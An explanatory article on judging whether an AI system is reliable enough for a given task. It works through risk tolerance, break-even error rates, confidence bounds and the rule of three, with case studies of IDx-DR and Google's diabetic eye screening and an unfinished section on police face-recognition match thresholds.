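# Context-dependent trust in AI: measuring a system against the risk its task can bear

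## What risk tolerance means and how to compare a system with it

Context-dependent trust in AI is the idea that people should decide task by task whether to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The same program can be good enough for one task and too dangerous for another, because its error rate and the harm its errors cause differ between tasks. The operator is the organisation that uses a system for a task and answers for the result. A hospital that runs eye-screening software and a police force that uses software to search photographs for a suspect's face are both operators, whether or not they built the software. Before the system starts work, the operator has to decide how many errors to accept, find a way to count them, and compare the count with the limit. The worst errors need a separate, stricter limit.

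Trust here means a person's or an organisation's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is how far the evidence shows that the system will do a given task acceptably in given conditions. People often trust a system on very little evidence, and sometimes distrust one that deserves more trust. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) want users to calibrate their trust, relying on a model only as much as its trustworthiness warrants. The evidence needed depends on the stakes, so a rough understanding of a model's performance may be enough for a low-risk task but not for a high-risk one.

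Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, reaches a similar view from philosophy. Ferrario starts with trust between people, where trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. An AI system's commitments come from its intended function and the setting in which it works. They may concern accuracy, stability over time, the treatment of different groups or the quality of explanations, and the documentation should record how far the system will meet each one. If nobody has stated what a system is for, there are no commitments to check, and the question of whether it deserves trust has no answer yet.

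Suppose a shop is considering an AI assistant for customer messages. The assistant might draft emails for a staff member to read before they go out, or it might issue refunds on its own. The shop runs 500 tests of each job and finds 4 errors in each, a rate of 0.8%. A bad draft means some rewriting, or an annoyed customer if the staff member misses the error. A wrong refund loses the shop money, and some customers will look for wording that produces one. It would be odd to treat the two results the same way just because the error rates match.

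### Who sets the limit

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In the framework, risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The term also applies to a whole society, which may accept a certain number of road deaths for the sake of driving.

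NIST does not say how much risk is too much, because the answer depends on the use, the law, industry norms and the organisation's resources, all of which change. It says operators should follow their sector's existing rules or, if there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also allows that there may be settings where nobody can yet specify a tolerance and a risk management framework is therefore not ready for use.

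This is a defensible position for a measurement agency, which has no special insight into how many wrong refunds a shop should bear. But it lets an operator that has already paid for a system look at the test results first and then set its tolerance just above them. NIST's companion playbook, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-1.5 Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented*, partly addresses this by advising organisations to identify a maximum tolerance above which they will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. The "go/no-go" decision may take the views of interested parties into account but should stay independent of their financial and reputational stakes. The playbook also recommends reviewing "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for giving a drug to patients or for conditions outside its approval. An example would be a shop that tested its assistant on emails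 and then let it issue refunds.

To check a system against a risk tolerance, an operator needs a performance threshold, the measured score that the system must reach before it may do the task. (The "match threshold" in face recognition is instead a system setting, the similarity score above which the system reports a match.) NIST (2023) leaves the choice of metric and the exact threshold to human judgment, and says that accuracy should be measured on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

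This is hard to do, and NIST lists several reasons. The shop probably bought its assistant from a developer that measures risk differently or does not disclose how it measures risk. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, and people can game or oversimplify the ones that exist. Results early in a system's life may not match later ones, and laboratory results may not match what happens with real customers. Some systems are too opaque for anyone to see why they fail. If a system replaces people, the operator also needs a human figure for comparison, which is hard to obtain because people and machines do the work differently. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. The playbook says that if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult, the organisation may consider a "no-go". These statements are compatible because, although ignorance is not evidence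 of danger, it is fair to expect an operator who wants to use a system on other people to find out how risky it is.

NIST is revising the framework. It released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026 (NIST, 2026), so version 1.0 is still the finished text. The draft is called the SI Risk Management Framework, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The name change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. The draft keeps the framework's four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

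European Union law comes closer to requiring a number. Most of the AI Act's duties concern systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 9* and *Article 15*, both published on the European Commission's site, set out two groups of these duties. Article 9 requires the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market, to reduce risks until the residual risk is "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article contains a figure, and Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. These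 duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product legislation.

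### Rating the evidence for a named task

Before comparing a system with a limit, it helps to know how good the evidence about the system is. Steinmetz and colleagues at Virginia Tech and two US national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, developed the Trust Calibration Maturity Model to rate that evidence. Each rating covers one system and one "target task". An expert who knows the system first names the user and the task, then assigns a level from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Level 1 means that nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps the user. Level 2 means basic steps, level 3 means systematic analysis, and level 4 means comprehensive analysis that also covers how the person and the machine work together. A system must meet every criterion of a level to receive it.

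The performance dimension records how well people know the system's performance, so a mediocre system can score high if people have measured it carefully. Level 2 requires results on a task similar to the target task. Level 3 requires systematic testing on the target task itself and an estimate of at least one measure of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measuring how well users do their own work with the system's help.

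Steinmetz and colleagues rated two systems as a demonstration. One was ChatGPT running on GPT-4, a 2023 model, used to help an analyst check reports against nuclear nonproliferation agreements. The other was PhaseNet, a specialised program that finds the arrival of seismic waves in sensor data, used to help an analyst detect earthquakes in Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT (GPT-4), questions on nuclear science | PhaseNet, seismic waves in Italy |
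|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on public science tests, but those tests did not cover the analyst's questions, and ChatGPT gave no measure of its uncertainty. The only public set of nuclear questions that the researchers knew of had 100 items. ChatGPT's transparency level was 1 because users have no access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. PhaseNet's recall on the Italian data was known to be 0.80, give or take 0.05, so it found about four in five of the wave arrivals it should have found. But nobody had estimated its robustness, and only someone comfortable with programming could use it.

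The model cannot determine whether a recall of 0.80 is enough, because it doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable. Steinmetz and colleagues leave the tolerance to the user and the task, and they admit that some of their criteria are subjective. The ratings are effective at keeping people from applying a good score on one task to a different task. For the shop, 500 tests on emails would be level 2 evidence about refunds at best. The 500 tests on refunds could reach level 3, provided that somebody also works out how uncertain the 0.8% is.

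### The break-even error rate

How could the shop arrive at a limit? While the AI Act was still a draft, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable, and urged lawmakers to bring in reasonableness and the weighing of costs against benefits. The simplest weighing of that kind needs two quantities. Let b be what the operator gains when the system gets a case right, after running costs, and let L be what it loses when the system gets one wrong. If the error rate is p, then over many cases a share 1 − p brings in b and a share p costs L. The average value of a case is

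(1 − p)b − pL.

Using the system pays when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives b − pb − pL > 0, which is the same as b > p(b + L), and therefore

p < b/(b + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. If an error does as much harm as a success does good, this rate is 50%. If L is much larger than b, it is roughly b/L, so errors that do ten times the damage have to be about ten times rarer.

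Suppose a usable email draft saves the shop 2 units and a bad one costs it 10. The ceiling on the error rate is then 2/12, or 16.7%. The assistant's error rate is 0.8%, so it passes easily, and it would still pass if it made twenty times as many errors. A correct refund also gains the shop 2 units, but a wrong one costs it 200, which lowers the ceiling to 2/202, or 0.99%. The assistant still passes, but only by about a fifth of a percentage point. If 0.8% is the true error rate, the shop gains 0.992 × 2 − 0.008 × 200 = 0.384 units on an average refund.

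These ceilings are accurate only if b and L are, and L is the more doubtful of the two. It may cover only the shop's own losses and omit the harm to a customer who did not get a refund they deserved. An operator that leaves out harm to other people sets its ceiling too high. If a fuller count put L at 300, the ceiling would be 0.66%, and no further statistics would be needed to show that the assistant fails.

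### The upper confidence bound

The number of errors in a test of 500 cases depends partly on chance. The shop found 4, but another 500 cases might have produced 2 or 7. The shop therefore needs the upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the test results. By the usual 95% convention, it is the rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. If the assistant's true error rate were 1%, the shop would expect 5 errors in 500 cases, so finding 4 would not be surprising. If the true rate were 1.8%, the shop would expect 9 errors and would find 4 or fewer in only about one test in twenty. The bound for 4 errors in 500 cases is therefore about 1.8%.

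This doesn't change the result for emails, since 1.8% is still far below 16.7%, but it reverses the result for refunds. The ceiling there is 0.99%, and the evidence does not rule out an error rate nearly twice as high, at which the shop would lose about 1.6 units on an average refund. An assistant exactly at the break-even rate would make 4 errors or fewer in about 45% of such test runs, so a best estimate below the ceiling is only weak evidence that the true rate is below it too.

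One could fairly object that the break-even rate comes from an argument about averages, so someone who cares only about averages should act on the best estimate and ignore the bound. But for refunds, whether the best estimate falls above or below the ceiling depends on the starting assumptions. Someone who initially gave every error rate from 0 to 100% equal weight would, after this test, expect a rate of (4 + 1)/(500 + 2), or 0.996%, just above the ceiling. Other reasonable starting assumptions put the estimate below it. The better argument for the bound is that some of the losses fall on customers who never agreed to the risk, and that the shop can usually run more tests next week but may not get the money back. A less demanding confidence level would make sense if delay were itself very harmful, as it might be with a medical system where patients otherwise get no care.

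With 500 tests, the assistant could meet the refund ceiling only by making at most one error, since one error gives a bound of about 0.95%. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.8% would do that well only about 9% of the time. A longer test could show that such an assistant meets the ceiling. If the shop ran 8,000 cases and found 64 errors, the error rate would still be 0.8%, but the bound would drop to about 0.98%, just under the ceiling.

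The shop could instead change the job by capping refunds so that a wrong one cost 50 units rather than 200. The ceiling would then rise to 2/52, or 3.8%, and the original 500 tests would be enough. The assistant would be trustworthy enough for the task without having improved. Another safeguard is escalation, which means handing a case to a person because the system is unsure or a rule requires it. Suppose 50 of the 500 tests were disputed claims and 2 of the 4 errors occurred among them. If staff take over all disputed claims, the assistant's record on the rest is 2 errors in 450, or 0.44%. The bound is still about 1.4%, too high for the original ceiling, because so few cases remain. If the shop chose which cases to escalate after seeing where the errors fell, the 0.44% is also biased in the assistant's favour, and only fresh tests can measure the remaining risk.

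### Comparison with the people who do the job now

The break-even rate compares using the assistant with not doing the job at all. Usually somebody does the job already. The human baseline is the error rate of the people or the process that the AI system would replace or assist. Call it h, and suppose that a clerk costs the shop s more per case than the assistant does. The clerk's average value per case is then (1 − h)b − hL − s. Setting the assistant's value above the clerk's and simplifying gives

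p < h + s/(b + L).

If the two cost the same to run, this means the assistant must make fewer errors than the clerk. A saving buys some extra tolerance, but not much when errors are expensive. If clerks get 0.5% of refunds wrong and the assistant saves half a unit on each, the assistant's ceiling is 0.5% + 0.5/202, or about 0.75%. The best estimate of the assistant's error rate, 0.8%, is above that ceiling, even though it is below the break-even rate of 0.99%. If clerks get 3% wrong, the assistant is the better choice even at its upper bound of 1.8%, but both are above the break-even rate. A shop that could stop giving refunds should then do so. One that has to give them should use the assistant and perhaps reconsider its refund policy.

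The baseline needs measuring as carefully as the system. Suppose an audit finds 9 errors in 500 refunds handled by clerks and 4 in 500 handled by the assistant. The difference isn't decisive, because if the two were equally accurate, 13 errors would still split at least this favourably to the assistant by chance about 13% of the time. Equal error rates can also hide unequal damage, which is one way to read NIST's remark that machines perform tasks differently from humans. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy gets some refunds wrong until a colleague notices, whereas an assistant that misreads it may repeat the mistake with every customer it deals with that night.

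### Rare disasters and the rule of three

So far L has been a single figure, an average over errors of all sizes. Suppose now that in one refund in 100,000, the assistant pays the same claim repeatedly until someone notices, which costs the shop 30,000 units. Spread over all refunds, this comes to 0.3 units each. The shop was gaining 0.384 units on an average refund, so it still gains on average, and using the assistant still passes the break-even test. But a shop that handles 50,000 refunds a year has a 39% chance of at least one such error in any year, and a single one wipes out more than eighteen months of gains. If the shop has no reserves to cover the loss, it will go out of business before it can benefit from the long-run average.

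Averages also let an operator trade small errors for large ones without noticing. In this example, one disaster costs as much as 150 ordinary wrong refunds, so an update that prevented 200 ordinary errors per 100,000 refunds but added one disaster would count as an improvement. The shop would probably not know it had made this trade, because 500 tests have a 99.5% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimate of L leaves out the 30,000.

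For this reason, operators need a catastrophic-error tolerance, a separate upper limit on how often the worst kind of error may occur, regardless of average performance. Aircraft regulators go further and set a lower permitted probability for each more serious class of failure. A sensible limit depends on how often the system will act. A limit of one disaster in 100,000 refunds would still leave this shop with a 39% chance of disaster each year. To reduce that chance to 1%, the shop would need a limit of one in 5 million.

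Can a test show that a system meets such a limit? Suppose the system goes through n independent trials without a single catastrophic failure. If the true failure rate is p, each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

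p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Even if none of the shop's 500 tests contained a disaster, they show only that disasters occur in fewer than about 0.6% of refunds, or one in 167. For a tolerance of one in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 trials without a disaster (3/0.00001). For one in 5 million, it needs about 15 million. The rule also applies to ordinary errors. A perfect score on the 100 nuclear questions that Steinmetz and colleagues mention would still have been consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

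If a person spends two minutes checking each result, 300,000 trials take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials. An operator can expect to demonstrate that a system meets the limit only if the system is much safer than the limit requires. A system that just meets the limit, failing once in 100,000 trials on average, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure, while a system ten times safer has about a 74% chance.

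Even 300,000 clean trials prove little unless they are independent. If the shop's testers write 3,000 different refund requests and have a computer rephrase each one a hundred times, they get 300,000 trials. But if the assistant handles all hundred versions of a request in much the same way, the testers have learned about only 3,000 situations, and the bound is closer to one in 1,000. Repeating one request helps show whether the assistant behaves consistently, which reliability metrics for AI agents measure, but it doesn't test new situations.

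The test cases must also resemble the cases the system will meet in use. In the shop's tests, 10% of the claims were disputed, and the assistant got 4% of those wrong, against 0.44% of the rest. If 30% of claims in real business are disputed, the same assistant will get about 1.5% of all claims wrong, well over the 0.99% ceiling. Fraud makes this worse, because people who find a weakness use it again and tell others. A disaster that only an unusual request triggers may be missing from every test case and then become common within a week of launch.

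Finally, the operator has to use the same system that it tested. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system, which sorts emergency patients by priority, during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The patients no longer resemble those in the original data, so the company retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints meant to reduce differences between age groups, and changes how the system explains itself. The hospital's engineers modify it further. The company insists that it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many of the clinicians think it needs a full new assessment. On Ferrario's account, the clinicians have the better case unless the documented commitments allowed for such changes from the start. A shop whose supplier updates the assistant every month has the same problem, because its 300,000 trials were run on a version that it may no longer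 be using.

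## An eye-screening system tested against accuracy targets fixed in advance

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised clinics to use it without a doctor reading the images. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine to receive that permission. The company behind it, then called IDx and now Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. IDx, not the clinics that operate the program, set the performance threshold, with advice from the FDA, before the main trial began.

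Diabetes can make the small blood vessels of the retina leak or close up, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to it each year, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The IDx-DR software allows the examination to take place in a family doctor's office. A staff member with four hours' training takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them. The software then recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). It recommends referral if it detects "more than mild" disease, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina. If the photographs are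 too poor, it gives no result.

### What a missed case and a false alarm cost

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A single error rate, like the refund shop's 0.8%, would combine missed cases with false alarms. In the IDx-DR trial, a program that cleared everybody would have been correct for 76% of patients while missing every case.

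In its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, FDA compared the two mistakes the system can make. A false alarm sends someone to a specialist for an examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway, so FDA saw no significant risk in it. The patient may still lose a day's work and spend weeks worrying. A missed case delays treatment, which FDA considered acceptable because the disease progresses slowly, a later screening may catch it, and patients should be seeing an eye specialist about other conditions.

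The last of these reasons is weak, since the system exists because so many patients don't go. Repeat screening is a better safeguard, but a limited one, because the software's mistakes are probably not independent from year to year. If they were, software that missed 13% of cases each year would miss the same person two years in a row less than 2% of the time. In a separate study for the FDA, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave the same answer all ten times for 23 of them. If it misses disease in an eye one year, it will probably miss it again the next unless the disease has become easier to see.

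### The trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care offices across the United States. All had diabetes, and none had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff has been the company's chief executive. To guard against bias, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the system and the results until the data were final.

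After the clinic's staff finished, a professional photographer took a fuller set of pictures of the same eyes with the pupils dilated. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these on an established severity scale, by majority vote and without seeing the software's result. Their grading was the reference standard, the judgement treated as correct.

Of the 892 people who completed everything, 40 had no usable grading from Wisconsin and 33 got no result from the software. That left 819, of whom 198 had more than mild disease and 621 did not. The software could read the images of 96.1% of people with a usable grading. Reaching that rate required at least one more round of photographs for about a third of participants and eye drops to widen the pupils for nearly a quarter.

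The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The specificity figure corrects for a change partway through the trial, when recruiters began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

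An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, where the experts graded the same pictures as the software. The Wisconsin readers had pictures that showed depth and covered more than twice the area, as well as a scan of the retina's thickness. The choice of grading rules can change the measured sensitivity even more. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (a 2025 review of diabetic retinopathy) describes a test of IDx-DR on Dutch patients that found 91% sensitivity under one set of rules and 68% under another.

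Doctors appear to find fewer cases than the software. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same severity scale. But those ophthalmologists saw different patients, and this trial did not test doctors alongside the software.

The software also flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Missing such a case is the closest this task comes to a catastrophic error, but the two targets set no separate limit for the most severe cases. Flagging 16 out of 16 is still compatible with a miss rate of about 17%.

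### Where 85% and 82.5% came from

The published targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues say only that these reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", and FDA's summary repeats the phrase almost word for word. Neither document bases the targets on the harm a missed case causes.

The statistical test used lower figures. To succeed, the trial had to reject two null hypotheses: that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the planners assumed when they worked out how many patients to recruit. With the planned 149 cases of disease, the trial would have had roughly an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 75% if its true value was 85%. People with undiagnosed disease are hard to find, and a trial with few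 of them can distinguish only between sensitivities that are far apart. This explains the reference to enrolment, and why the threshold was lower for sensitivity than for specificity even though a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

The lower ends of both confidence intervals were well above the null values. For specificity, the lower end was 88.3%, also above the 82.5% target, but for sensitivity it was 81.8%, below the 85% target. The upper confidence bound on the miss rate was therefore about 18%, compared with the 15% implied by the target. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find 173 or more of 198 cases in about one trial in five. To show that sensitivity was above 85%, the researchers would have needed roughly four times as many people with the disease.

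Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets. Its best estimate of sensitivity did, but part of the interval fell below the target. Under the trial's rule, finding about 81% of the cases would have been enough. The researchers also checked the effect of the 40 people without a grading by assuming that the software had been wrong about every one. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower end of 76.7%, still above the 75% threshold.

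Fixing the targets in advance was still useful because it kept IDx from fitting them to the results, but it did not make 85% the right number. The makers of AEYE-DS, a rival system for the same disease, used targets of 82% and 87%, as Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The IDx figures have also gained more authority than their origin justifies. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a comparison of several systems in India, treats 85% sensitivity as FDA's general threshold and uses it to judge a system for clinics that the American planners never had in mind.

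### The same system in two populations

The number of people a clinic puts at risk with a system this accurate depends on how many of its patients have the disease. In the trial, about 24% did, partly because the recruiters looked for them. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), a study of a different program, only 25 of 1,051 patients (2.4%) had disease serious enough to refer. The table applies IDx-DR's 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity to 1,000 patients at each rate.

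| Per 1,000 patients | 24% have the disease | 2.4% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 240 | 24 |
| Cases found | 209 | 21 |
| Cases missed | 31 | 3 |
| False alarms | 71 | 91 |
| Referrals that are correct | 75% | 19% |
| Clear results that are wrong | 4.3% | 0.3% |

Where the disease is common, missed cases are the main worry, and about one in 23 people who get a clear result has the disease. If sensitivity is at the lower end of its interval, the clinic misses 44 people rather than 31. Where the disease is rare, a clear result is very reliable, but specialists see more than four healthy people for every patient who needs them. In a region with few specialists, this leaves fewer appointments for other patients.

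The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but it may not. In its trial, IDx-DR caught every patient above the lowest grade of moderate retinopathy, so its misses were among the milder cases or those with swelling. None of the 25 referable patients in the routine-care study had severe disease, and IDx-DR's sensitivity might be lower than 87% in a group like that.

Operators might want different settings for such different populations, but IDx-DR's cut-off is fixed. RetCAD, a European rival, scores each eye from 0 to 5, and in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tried changing the score at which a German hospital would refer patients. A lower cut-off raised sensitivity on usable images from 70.4% to 93.6% but reduced specificity from 93.9% to 69.1%. They chose and tested the cut-off on the same patients, so it would probably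 perform somewhat worse on new ones.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google took its own eye-screening system there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy.

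Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the software at 11 clinics and interviewed them. The developers had designed it to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. Nurses often worked in bad light and under time pressure, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. It then referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses were annoyed when a rejected picture looked fine to them, and some spent time retaking or editing it. The software also had to upload each image, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the hardship of a referral, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

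Sensitivity and specificity don't measure any of this, because they cover only the images that the software grades. A stricter image check can raise both figures while leaving more patients without a result. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the escalation rule, so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records and rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. The new rule spared patients unnecessary journeys without any improvement in the software.

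In a later, larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), the system screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, and regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists found 84.8%, at almost the same specificity. This is a fairer human baseline than IDx-DR had, because people and software judged the same patients. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

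### Results from routine use

More recent studies show the same pattern. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 34 real-world studies that found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% among images good enough to grade. Sensitivity can be much lower when unreadable images are counted. Poschkamp and colleagues followed 1,716 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, and found that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90.2% on readable images but 52.7% across all patients. Of the 313 people with more than mild disease, the software wrongly cleared 18 and gave no answer for another 130.

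Whether those 130 people come to harm depends on what the clinic does next. Under the FDA's labelling, American clinics should immediately retest or refer patients who get no result. If the German hospital referred everyone without a result, 94% of the people with the disease would reach a specialist, and only two of the 18 wrongly cleared patients would have severe disease. But specialists would have to examine 900 of the 1,716 patients, 571 of them only because the software gave no result.

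In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in 875 patients at the same hospital. Only 63.4% got a result, compared with 96.1% of graded participants in the American trial. Staff used no eye drops and could not retake pictures the software had rejected, because a busy clinic was assumed to have no time for either. The trial's procedure had included both, so the hospital was in effect using a different system, and its patients were more often seriously ill. Among patients with pupils under 3 mm wide, only 32% got a result. Those who did were 46 years old on average, while those with unreadable images averaged 61. A medical student's share of unreadable images fell with practice from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

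Google's system has the largest record in actual use. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of 4,537 images after the system had screened about 600,000 people. Sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%. The software graded the remaining four cases as moderate, which still meant a referral, so it referred every patient in the sample with advanced disease. The sample contained at most 146 such patients, so by the rule of three the true rate of missed referrals could still be about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that clinics have referred at least 22,200 people with advanced disease since 2019. At a 2% miss rate, the software would have missed about 450 more. The researchers also kept only images on which three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

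### Monitoring and changing an authorised system

In 2018, FDA authorised IDx-DR for general use in a single step, whereas Utah later required an AI system for prescription renewals to qualify for independent operation in stages. FDA's decision set conditions for all devices of this type, including clinical testing with confidence intervals, a training programme and warnings on the label. The maker must also have a protocol that specifies how large a software change must be to require a new submission to FDA. None of the conditions requires anyone to keep measuring accuracy once clinics are using the system.

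IDx-DR version 2.3 went through such a submission, which took 269 days and ended in clearance in June 2022. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested the new version on data from the 2017 trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the trial data is a good way to check that an update has broken nothing, but it can't show whether patients, cameras or staff have changed since 2017. The 510k Database records that the clearance included no predetermined change control plan. Under such a plan, FDA approves a list of future changes and the tests for them in advance, so the maker can make those changes without a new submission. FDA has since encouraged these plans for AI devices in guidance it finalised in December 2024.

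FDA relies heavily on reports of harm to learn about problems with devices in use. Its *Total Product Life Cycle* page for these devices lists three manufacturers and a single report, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised eye pressure. This low count is not reassuring, because a patient whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain, and if their sight fails years later, people may not connect it with the screening. Regular sampling, as Brant and colleagues did in India, can find such errors. They believe their study, which came seven years after FDA's decision on IDx-DR, was the first large one of its kind for any authorised AI device in ophthalmology, and they want every maker to publish one.

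### Accuracy and eyesight

Patients care about keeping their sight, and accuracy is only a proxy for that, since an accurate referral doesn't help a person who never goes to the appointment. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for AI screening comes from studies of diagnostic accuracy rather than from trials of patient outcomes.

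There is good reason to accept a grade on a severity scale in place of blindness itself, because doctors already know what the disease does and how to treat it. Brant and colleagues note that about half of eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years without treatment. Laser treatment and injections greatly reduce the risk. A trial that counted blindness directly would also have to follow thousands of people for years, and some of them would go without screening in the meantime. But the grade doesn't show whether patients act on the result.

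Limited but encouraging evidence suggests that AI screening leads more patients to see an eye specialist. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine and found that those at risk were more likely to see a specialist if their clinic used AI screening. They adjusted for social and medical differences but did not assign patients at random, and Abràmoff is a co-author. In a randomised trial in Rwanda, also described in the 2025 review, 51.5% of referred patients attended when AI gave them the result, compared with 39.6% in the other group.

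Even at the better rate, nearly half of referred patients did not attend. In a clinic with IDx-DR's sensitivity and the Rwandan attendance rate, about 45% of people with the disease would reach a specialist. Software that detected every case would raise that to 51.5%, while getting 80% of referred patients to attend, with the same software, would raise it to 70%.

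## Police face recognition, where the operator sets the match threshold

Police who use face recognition software choose their own match threshold, whereas clinics that use IDx-DR cannot change its cut-off. A lower threshold finds more suspects but also flags more innocent people. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has counted missed suspects and false matches at a range of thresholds, and its results show how much harm each setting does and who is harmed.

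### How the match threshold turns scores into alerts

The software finds the face in a picture and extracts features from it. It compares these with the features of a stored photograph and produces a comparison score, a number that measures how similar the two faces are. If the score is above the match threshold, the software reports a match. Each product has its own scale, so a score of 0.6 may be high in one and low in another.

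Suppose a street camera scans three people. A wanted man in good light scores 0.75 against his police photograph, a wanted woman with a shadow over her eyes scores 0.61 against hers, and a passer-by who resembles somebody on the police's list scores 0.59. At a threshold of 0.56, the police get an alert for all three. At 0.60, they get alerts only for the two wanted people. At 0.62, they miss the woman.

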